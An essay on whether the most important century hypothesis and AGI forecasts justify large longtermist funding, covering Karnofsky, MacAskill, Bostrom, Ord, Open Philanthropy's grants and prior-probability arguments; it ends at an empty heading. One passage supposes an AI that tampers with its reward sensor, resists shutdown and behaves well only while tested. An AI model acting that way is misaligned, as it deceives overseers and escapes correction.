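# Do the most important century hypothesis and near-term AGI forecasts justify large longtermist funding?

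## The claim, and what a donor must believe to act on it

The most important century hypothesis is that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, most likely because of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed it in *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021). Many of the people it persuaded belong to effective altruism, a loose movement of people who try to use data and careful argument to find where their money and time will help others most. Some of them also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years or a few decades, and they conclude from these two beliefs that philanthropists should spend heavily, and soon, on making advanced AI safe.

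The conclusion is contentious even among sympathisers. In an AFP explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026, Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports effective altruism, named the movement's three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and called the last "the most controversial one".

### A billion dollars and three uses for it

Suppose a donor has one billion dollars. She can fund work on AI risk, which means technical research into making AI systems do what people intend and policy work on how governments and companies handle them. She can buy insecticide-treated bednets for malarial regions. Or she can invest the money and decide later.

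The nets are the easiest to price. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill take about $4,000 as the average cost of saving a life this way, so the billion would save 250,000 lives if that cost holds at this scale. The cost may rise somewhat, because extra money tends to go to programmes that do less good per dollar. The evaluator GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it had lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times as it came to expect more money.

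A dollar in the investment account that grows 5% a year becomes $17,000 in 200 years, according to an example in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's later work on the question. At that rate, the donor's billion would become $17 trillion, provided that nobody raids, taxes or loses it.

Nobody has a comparable price for reducing AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill favour spending on it, but concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates of what that spending achieves.

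Coefficient Giving faced the choice at this scale in 2026 and took two of the options. Called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, it gives mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. It was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed another $1 billion to global health in its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

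### The terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A government that pays extra to bury nuclear waste so the waste won't poison people 5,000 years from now is acting on a longtermist reason, whatever else it spends money on.

Strong longtermism makes the further claim that far-future effects matter most when we choose among our options. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to the decisions they regard as most important, such as how to spend money that can go to any cause, or which career to choose. They claim that in these decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now. A strong longtermist with the billion would compare her three options by their effects after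 about 2126, and would use the lives saved this decade mainly to decide between close contenders. She can accept that the nets do a lot of good and still think that something else does many times more.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a dictatorship that used AI police and an AI army to make itself permanent, even if the population stayed large. The Black Death was not one, because the societies it struck recovered.

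AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A system might qualify if it could draft a contract, prove a theorem and plan a factory as well as professionals in those fields. Forecasters' exact definitions differ, so two forecasts of "AGI" may be about different events.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by the size of its effect, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His examples include a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system could be transformative without being AGI, because it might be very bad at most jobs. A change as large as the industrial revolution is a high bar.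 Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found a much larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. Donors who fund work on existential risk rely heavily on this idea, since any one grant will probably not determine whether a catastrophe happens.

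### Five claims

A donor who reasons from the hypothesis and the forecasts to a large grant relies on five claims:

1. The long-run future matters greatly.
2. This century has unusual power over it.
3. AGI is likely soon enough to matter.
4. Money can change the outcome for the better.
5. Spending now on this beats both other causes and waiting.

People tend to accept or reject these as a bundle, yet it is easy to describe a sensible person who denies exactly one.

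A donor who cares only about people alive today can still agree that AGI is near, that this century will determine what happens in later ones, and that safety research works. She may fund AI safety to protect her contemporaries. Giving no weight to future people removes one argument for the grant, but other arguments remain.

A longtermist can doubt that the present century is special. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, separated strong longtermism from the hinge of history hypothesis, which he defined as the claim that the present is the most influential time ever. He called the two views "very different claims" and found it striking that the same people so often held both. In later work he loosened the hypothesis to the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. In his sense, a time is influential if a unit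 of resources spent directly then does a great deal of expected good. This requires both a turning point and people who understand it well enough to act. AGI could arrive in 2030 without making this the decisive century if the institutions that last take shape in the 2300s.

A decisive century also does not require early AGI. Engineered pandemics or nuclear war could make it decisive on their own. AGI arriving in 2085 could fully confirm Karnofsky's hypothesis and still leave today's donor half a century to learn and earn interest.

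Even if AGI is five years off and everything depends on how it goes, the billion may achieve nothing, because the research takes ten years or because the important choices belong to a few companies and governments that no grantee can influence. It may even do harm. Karnofsky warned in his series that many actions might make things better or worse, and that it is hard to say which. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, discuss one such case. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued that faster economic growth lowers existential risk by shortening the dangerous period before technology and wealth make the world safe. Greaves and Tarsney answer that faster growth could also bring AGI forward, to a time when the governments and companies controlling it have worse values than they would have had later. They do not know which effect is larger.

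According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and vet the projects.

The claim that spending now is best can be false even if the rest of the argument is true. A dollar spent on preventing engineered pandemics might reduce existential risk more than a dollar spent on AI. Investing the money to give later might also do more good, because researchers in 2035 will know far better what to fund. Coefficient Giving argues against waiting because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Short timelines, meaning forecasts that AGI will probably arrive soon, do not settle whether to fund AI work or malaria nets, because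 they are also a reason to buy nets soon. When it announced its health commitment, Coefficient Giving reasoned that transformative AI, if people navigate it safely, could make the world so much richer that global health would need less charity afterwards.

None of the five has to be certain. They also depend on one another, so a donor cannot estimate each probability separately and multiply them. For example, if AGI is three years away, this century is more likely to be decisive, but there is less time for money to help.

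### The expected benefit of a grant

The comparison that the donor has to make fits in a line:

expected benefit of a grant = change in the probability of catastrophe × value at stake

The donor makes the grant if Δp × V > B, where Δp is the amount by which the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe, V is the value that the catastrophe would destroy, and B is the benefit of the best alternative use of the same money. The reduction Δp equals the chance of catastrophe without the grant multiplied by the fraction of that chance that the grant removes.

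This example uses invented round numbers. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and a billion-dollar grant removes one ten-thousandth of that risk, then Δp is one in 100,000. With 100 billion lives at stake, the grant saves a million lives in expectation. If the same money spent on bed nets would save 200,000 lives, the AI grant saves five times as many in expectation. The smallest Δp that would justify the grant is B/V, which is 200,000 divided by 100 billion, or one in 500,000.

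The table changes one invented input at a time and leaves the others where they were.

| Input (invented) | Low value | Expected lives saved | High value | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without the grant | 1% | 100,000 | 50% | 5 million |
| Fraction of that chance the grant removes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 million |
| Lives at stake | 8 billion | 80,000 | 100 trillion | 1 billion |

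Any one of the low values is enough to make the nets the better choice. Moving from the low value to the high one multiplies the answer by 50 for the chance of catastrophe, by 10,000 for the fraction removed and by 12,500 for the lives at stake. The number of lives at stake therefore changes the answer most, though only narrowly on these ranges. Its lead is much larger with the figures philosophers actually use. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future lives: 10^14, 10^18 and 10^24. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending averts 1% of it, the same one-in-100,000 reduction in risk as in the invented case. Each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives on the smallest estimate and a trillion on the largest, against 0.025 lives through nets. A donor who accepts even the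 smallest estimate, along with Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what the money does, has more or less accepted the case for the grant.

The fraction of the risk removed deserves as much suspicion, because the donation could increase the risk instead. If the billion raised the risk by one ten-thousandth, say by helping a careless company move faster, the invented case would become an expected loss of a million lives, and the loss would be greater if the future were larger.

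The AGI forecasts affect the chance of catastrophe, which has the narrowest range in the table. They matter more in B, because investing is one of the alternatives. At 5% a year, the billion dollars doubles in about 14 years. If AGI is 40 years away, a patient donor who waits that long still has 26 years to use the two billion. If AGI is ten years away, she will have missed the event she was saving for.

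### Some money, a large share, nearly everything

A grant that passes this test deserves funding ahead of the nets, but the test doesn't settle how much donors should give to AI safety overall. "Longtermists should fund AI safety" can mean that donors should give it some of their money, a large share, or nearly all.

A donor needs very little belief in the hypothesis to justify some funding. MacAskill doubted that we live at the hinge of history, but found it plausible that even a 0.1% credence in the idea would justify devoting significant resources to the work that would be best if it were true.

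A donor must believe more to give AI a large share of funding. For Karnofsky in 2016, the further belief was a forecast that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it as highly as he planned to. As an example of a large share, Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, out of over $1 billion it directed in all. That is about a third, allowing for some difference in how the two totals are counted.

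Whether large longtermist funding is justified depends mostly on how fast returns diminish, but the usual calculations concern only the next dollar. Greaves and Tarsney show how much this matters with a simple model of the world's budget. Money can go to present consumption or to reducing existential risk, and returns to both are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending buys the same additional benefit and the value of one more dollar halves. The world initially spends 0.001% of its GDP, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. Giving everyone alive $500 a year, roughly what the very poorest live on, would take 4% of GDP, or 4,000 times as much. If the next dollar for risk reduction does k times as much good as a dollar for someone at that income, the best ratio of risk spending to consumption is k/4,000.

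The world should spend about 0.25% of GDP on existential risk if k is 10, and about 71% if k is 10,000. Greaves and Tarsney report that longtermists hold views at both ends of this range, with reasonable grounds for either. Both groups agree that the next dollar should go to risk reduction. Greaves and Tarsney also call the evidence for logarithmic returns far from conclusive. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would remain true if 10% of global GDP already went to the best long-term projects.

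These are shares of the world's income, and a single donor's share can differ. A donor with $1,000 can give all of it to one cause without affecting the returns. But if a donor adds $1 billion in one year to a field that otherwise spends $1 billion, the next dollar does half as much good as her first, under the logarithmic assumption.

Even if giving nearly everything would do the most good, a donor could deny that she ought to do it. Some would reply with what the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls the stakes principle, which holds that when enough is at stake, personal prerogatives and moral constraints become insignificant and one ought simply to do whatever is best. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting this principle. Greaves and Tarsney imagine what full compliance might look like, with most people working on existential threats and living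 on rice and beans, with little healthcare and no arts. They expect that in practice such demands would lead to burnout and backlash. But they think a donor who refuses such extreme sacrifice shouldn't conclude that she owes future generations nothing, just as someone who declines to give 99% of her income to the world's poorest doesn't usually conclude that she owes them nothing.

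## 1984 to 2018: from a philosopher's remark to the first AI grants

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit claimed almost in passing that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He gave this as his reason for calling the part of moral theory that deals with future generations the most important part. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote again that "We live during the hinge of history." He said that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors. He thought that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

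MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit asserts this in his written work without arguing for it. Parfit did argue for it in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case, only humans could found a civilisation that lasts billions of years, and "we could blow it, we could end it". His simplest example of how it could end was a large asteroid. He said the danger will be less critical once people have settled other planets.

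That argument is a reason to expect the risk to fall one day, but not to think it is higher now than in 1500, since asteroids threatened people then too. Settling Mars would also be little protection against a hostile AI that could travel there. Parfit spoke of "the next few centuries", but a donor deciding what to do this year needs to know about the next few decades.

In 1994 the astronomer Carl Sagan offered a reason for thinking the danger is new. He imagined a progression that might be familiar on many worlds, in which life forms, intelligence evolves, and science then gives its inventors the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. This was a conjecture, and we know of no other civilisation on which to test it. MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, though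 Parfit's first remark came ten years before this passage. MacAskill adds that a time of perils gives us a special reason to act only if the risk later falls and we can do something about it now. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect.

### Bostrom's step from the number of lives to safety

Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) how many potential lives are lost for each century that people delay settling space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, to contain 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated minds at once, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29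 per second. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he recalculated with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of over ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than developing technology as fast as possible. People can realistically change the date of space settlement by years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, settling space ten million years late loses 1% of it. Adding one percentage point to the risk of never settling it loses the same amount in expectation. Bostrom therefore told utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, to make reducing existential risk their first priority.

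The number of lives cancels out when comparing safety with speed, since it multiplies both sides. Safety is better by the same factor whether the figure is 10^38 lives per century or 10^23. The number does matter when a donor compares safety with bed nets.

Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that it does not shrink much with distance in time. He reached a different answer for someone who cares mainly about people already alive. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living, a loss he placed in the same "big ballpark" as poverty and disease. Such a person might also want faster progress, in the hope of living long enough to enjoy it.

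He also assumed that people can change the probability of extinction, but he named no project that would do so and estimated no cost. His argument applies equally to any century in which people could lower the risk, so it gives no special reason to focus on the 21st. Nick Beckstead defended the priority of the far future at greater length in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), but donors still needed a reason to act on it now.

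Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied a candidate in superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. MacAskill associates Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the view that an AI system improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and perhaps within days or weeks outstrips the rest of humanity combined. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence "might well get a decisive strategic advantage", after which its goals would determine how all the resources within reach were used. This would be value lock-in, whether the goals were the machine's own or ones people had given it.

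He was more cautious about the date, giving human-level machine intelligence a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving much sooner or much later.

### Open Philanthropy makes AI a priority

Holden Karnofsky knew these arguments for years before he acted on them. GiveWell had been talking since 2011 with the Singularity Institute, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. In 2014 Karnofsky still said that he could see how to do good in Africa but not in the far future. He later said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* that he had had no specific rebuttal and that the story had just sounded crazy. He attributed a little over half of his change of mind to further thought and to learning what researchers could do about the risk, and most of the rest to the progress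 of deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported the results of a brief investigation of the field. That year the organisation co-funded a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, and Elon Musk provided most of the money. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority.

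Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI in the 20 years to 2036. He called this forecast moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield a figure of at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, because he thought most respondents were answering off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers who were also his friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three colleagues, they listed the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined judgement pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

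Karnofsky had earlier criticised reasoning that resembles "Pascal's mugging", in which someone justifies a costly act by a tiny, made-up chance of an enormous payoff. He defended his 10% estimate by saying that he could tell that probability apart from smaller ones. For example, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. He also admitted that outsiders had little reason to be convinced, since his view came from many undocumented conversations.

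In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky used the forecast to assess AI risk against Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing causes. On the first, importance, he argued that transformative AI could give a terrorist or a dictator enormous power, or could cause a global catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think the overall likelihood of a catastrophic accident was high, and he expected AI to do more good than harm. But he judged the stakes to be so much larger than those of any US policy cause the organisation had considered that they more than made up for the cause having a 10% chance of being relevant within 20 years.

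On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working on these risks, and no private funder of comparable size apart from Musk. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, since transformative AI might also be more than a century away. He now thought some technical problems could already be worked on. For instance, a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then resist being switched off. It might behave well in every test and do this only after release. Even if research on such problems led nowhere, the money would train people who could respond later. He treated 20 years as urgent because philanthropists who build a new field often wait a long time for results.

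This case compared AI with the industrial revolution and used none of Bostrom's figures for future lives. Someone who cared only about the next few generations could have accepted most of it. The forecast was the weaker part. Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber" of advisers and effective altruists, and asked 35 outside AI researchers for conversations, of whom 25 agreed. Most of those 25 were generally supportive but had thought little about the subject. A few prominent researchers who he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk.

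### Why a funder might split its money

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy did not give all its money to AI, even if AI was an outlier in importance. He defined a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, that favours one kind of giving over others.

He began with the case for concentrating funding on one cause. GiveWell estimated that bed nets prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens gained the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, and none if hens have no moral importance. The two are about equal only on a narrow range of views, so one is probably far better than the other. A funder who cares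 only about expected value would then give all its money to its best guess.

Karnofsky's first reply was that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal portions of money and ten worldviews to choose from. One portion does five units of good if it goes to the best worldview and one unit in any of the others. Putting all ten portions into the best worldview does ten units of good, while giving one portion to each does 14. The funder could do still more good by giving the best worldview a little over half the money, which is the ideal share if every tenfold increase doubles the good.

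The result depends on how much better the favourite is than the others. If it is nine times as good, the two plans tie. If it is 1,000 times as good, concentrating does 2,000 units of good and an even split does 1,009. Karnofsky accepted that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. But he denied that any worldview had such a lead once he accounted for all his uncertainty, including his doubts about calculating expected value at all. He found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally, and a follower of Bostrom would challenge him on this point. A funder who takes the astronomical numbers at face value can't use diminishing returns to justify much spending on anything else.

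Karnofsky's second reply works even if the worldviews share no scale of value. People with different values, before knowing which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever gets most of the money will also fund the others' causes, up to the point where returns diminish sharply. Under his guess about returns, the rich person would achieve about half as much by her own values, and everyone else would gain far more than that. He also wanted staff in several fields so that Open Philanthropy could move money quickly if it changed its mind.

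He recommended this only to large funders, not to someone giving $100,000 a year. He had no formula for the shares. Just over a year later, Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) proposed dividing the capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, partly according to how plausible each one seemed and how much was at stake if it was right.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

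The largest early AI grant went to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory founded in 2015 to develop safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced the grant of $10 million a year for three years. For comparison, donors gave just over $100 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in all of 2016, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities.

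OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It reasoned that AI risk work would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then quite likely have far more influence over the outcome than any group working only on safety.

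The announcement also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei was also one of the three friends behind the 10% forecast, and Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories of this kind. The people who supplied the forecast, assessed OpenAI and did some of its research therefore overlapped. This does not show that the judgement was wrong, but it is the echo chamber that Karnofsky had worried about a year earlier.

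OpenAI's founding backers had already committed $1 billion, more than 30 times the size of the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected that if the grant money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal. He thought OpenAI was getting an endorsement, because a funder known for its concern about AI risk was vouching for it as a safety project. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

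The more serious charge is that the grant helped to speed up AI. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released in January 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He said it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He added that the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. He called the question "highly debatable" and gave no example of a decision that his seat on the board had changed.

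Judging the grant requires knowing what OpenAI would have done without the money. If its other backers would have given more, or it would have sought outside investors a little sooner, the grant barely affected the pace of AI, and even a small improvement in safety could justify it. If the money paid for experiments that OpenAI would otherwise have cut, and their success attracted later investment, the grant slightly sped up the AI race. Since Open Philanthropy valued the grant mainly for the influence it brought, the case for it depends on what happened in board meetings that outsiders cannot examine.

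## 2019 to 2022: is this really the most influential time?

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. A donor who can invest her money also has to compare those 20 years with every later time when someone could spend it. MacAskill made that comparison in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and reworked it into a 2020 paper that appeared in a volume on Parfit in 2022. He concluded that we are probably not among the most influential people who will ever live, and that this is a reason to invest money for later instead of spending it now.

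### What makes a time influential

The influentialness of a time is the expected good that a unit of resources would do if someone spent it directly then, whether or not anyone does. In MacAskill's example, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of entering politics, was highly influential even if she kept quiet. Influentialness also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer may have had a chance to shape the whole human future without any way of knowing it, and MacAskill would call that time "pivotal" but not particularly influential.

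A donor may therefore do best by passing her money to someone who lives in a calmer time and understands more. Suppose the right project does one unit of good and the wrong one does none. If she has a 60% chance of picking the right one and her successor has an 80% chance, handing the money over does 0.2 more units of good in expectation.

MacAskill compared the influence of different centuries in 2019, but in 2020 he compared individual people instead, because people alive at the same time have different opportunities. A farmer in the Central African Republic can't fund AI safety research, however decisive the century is. MacAskill tested the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, say the top million, in a civilisation that will have an astronomical number of people.

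MacAskill knew of two views that might support the claim that this is the most influential time. One is that we live in a time of perils, which began with nuclear weapons. The other is that value lock-in is coming, most likely through advanced AI. If the lock-in view is right, almost everything that matters for the fate of the universe happens around now, within a period of a few decades or a century. MacAskill called this "an astonishing claim to make".

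### The odds against being special

MacAskill's first argument concerns the prior, the probability we should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. He sets the prior with the self-sampling assumption, under which each of us should reason as if we were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. For example, the prior probability that a Scot is one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

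The same rule gives the hinge claim a tiny prior, because so many people may be still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. At a billion people per century, that makes ten thousand trillion future people. If they settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people per star, the total is a trillion trillion, and the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

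Evidence can raise a low prior. Its strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely we would be to see the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

Raising the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten means raising the odds from about 1:100,000,000 to 1:9. That takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to ten million. A factor of 100 counts as "decisive" evidence. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a factor of about three under reasonable assumptions. It would take about 15 independent trials of that strength, all supporting the same conclusion, to reach ten million.

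The evidence for a time of perils or a coming lock-in consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened. In 2020 few outside critics had examined these arguments closely. MacAskill saw no reason to give them much more weight than he would give one good trial.

### Why the claim is "fishy"

A low prior is not enough to defeat a claim, because ordinary observation routinely overcomes worse odds. If someone deals out a shuffled pack of cards, the order on the table had a prior probability of about one in 10^68, and you should still believe what you see. MacAskill therefore adds that the hinge claim is "fishy", meaning that it is unlikely and that there is another, reasonably plausible explanation of why it seems true. For example, if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you should conclude that nobody shuffled them.

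The other explanation for why we seem to live at the hinge of history is bad reasoning. Events around us are more vivid to us than those of 1400 or 2400. People who want the world to do more about extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high, and MacAskill counts himself among them. People in the past have also thought this about their own times. The Qin dynasty philosopher Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

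MacAskill's 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, includes a rough calculation of this effect. He assumed that people at the true hinge would certainly see apparent evidence for it, and that people at any other time would have a 1% chance of seeing such evidence. That amounts to one misleading century in the past 10,000 years. He thought this conservative, since the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars might all have looked like hinges. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises his 2019 prior of one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Karnofsky later answered this kind of suspicion by arguing that every view of humanity's long-run future is strange.

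After weighing other considerations, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". He thought that even 0.1% might be enough to justify significant spending, so by his estimates a donor can reject the hypothesis and still fund AI safety. His scepticism mainly affects how much money donors should save for later.

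### Two ways in which the present is unusual

MacAskill thought that rapid economic growth was the best reason to believe we live at an unusually influential time. The world economy was growing by about 3.5% a year, and even 2% growth could not go on for long, because after 10,000 years the economy would have to produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So we live in an exceptional period, and when people invent things this fast, they are more likely to discover a technology that determines the future. Someone who thinks it 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of exceptional growth should think it at least 10% likely that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

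We also live on one planet, so any given sum is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy, and one person can reach almost everyone else instantly. MacAskill believed this should make us much more confident in the hinge claim.

But neither reason supports spending in 2020 rather than 2320. Ten thousand years is a long time, and people may stay on or near the Earth for all of it. A donor, though, only has to compare herself with people who might inherit her money, perhaps over the next thousand years, rather than with everyone in the future. If 100 billion people live in that time, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in 100,000. MacAskill accepted that this restricted claim is much more plausible but still thought it unlikely, because it is much harder to show that we matter more than people in 2320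 than to show that the coming millennium matters more than later ones.

### What changed after 1600

In his second argument, which does not depend on a prior, MacAskill asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have tried to improve the long-run future directly or passed the money on to us. That person believed that witches could summon storms and that straw produced mice. He knew nothing about asteroid risk and could have done nothing about it. He probably also thought that slavery was natural and that torturing heretics was just. MacAskill thinks it is relatively clear that we should want him to pass the money on.

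The same is largely true of more recent donors, though less clearly. In 1970 nobody had described nuclear winter, and population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come about, was not yet a serious field. A donor in 1920 could not have bought cheap life-saving medicines for the poor, because the technology did not exist. Influentialness has therefore risen, mainly because people know more, and MacAskill expects it to keep rising. We still don't know how AI will develop, whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. People who have answered these questions will probably spend the money better.

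He does not conclude that donors should wait forever. Learning will slow down, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

The argument works only if the better-informed people of the future can still change things. If a regime makes its values permanent in 2060, a wise donor in 2200 won't be able to change them. We can't tell from the history of science since 1600 whether that will happen.

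### Ord and Shlegeris on the prior

Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put existential risk this century at about one in six, thought that MacAskill's conclusion depended mostly on his choice of prior, and that the choice was wrong. Extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once. If every century carries the same chance of such an event, it is more likely to happen in the third century than in the three-thousandth, because by the three-thousandth it has probably happened already.

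Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event whose chance per period is unknown. If the event hasn't happened in n periods, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure history in lives instead of years. About one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived is alive now, so the coming century counts as roughly a twentieth of history so far, and the probability rises to about 5%. He preferred a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which halves this to 2.5%. If we start from 5%, evidence no stronger than one of MacAskill's trials would raise the probability above 10%.

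MacAskill answered that the result depends heavily on where one starts counting, and that the same method would have predicted that the most influential people were very likely in the past. The method also treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". Ord defended this on the grounds that a funny person in 1700 doesn't prevent a funnier one in 2300, whereas extinction in 1700 would have prevented everything after it. He offered his exact formula mostly to illustrate the weaker point that the prior should fall with time.

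I think Ord is right about that weaker point, but his 5% is the probability of a decisive event.

A donor also needs to know whether anyone can change how the event turns out, and whether she is better placed to do so than the people who might inherit her money.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that if humanity has a vast future, the surprising thing is that we are among the first hundred billion or so people. Once we accept that, it is less surprising that we would be influential, since early people are few, share one planet and can still go extinct together. Suppose a hundred trillion people will live and the million most influential are all among the first hundred billion. Someone who knows she is one of those early people then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the top million, 1,000 times MacAskill's figure. Shlegeris concluded that someone who trusts the low prior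 should doubt that humanity has a long future, or suspect that she lives in a simulation, before she doubts that early people have influence.

He also used the same argument against saving. If money can grow for centuries, the people who live early enough to invest it have extraordinary influence over the future, which should seem just as suspicious.

### Mogensen's correction

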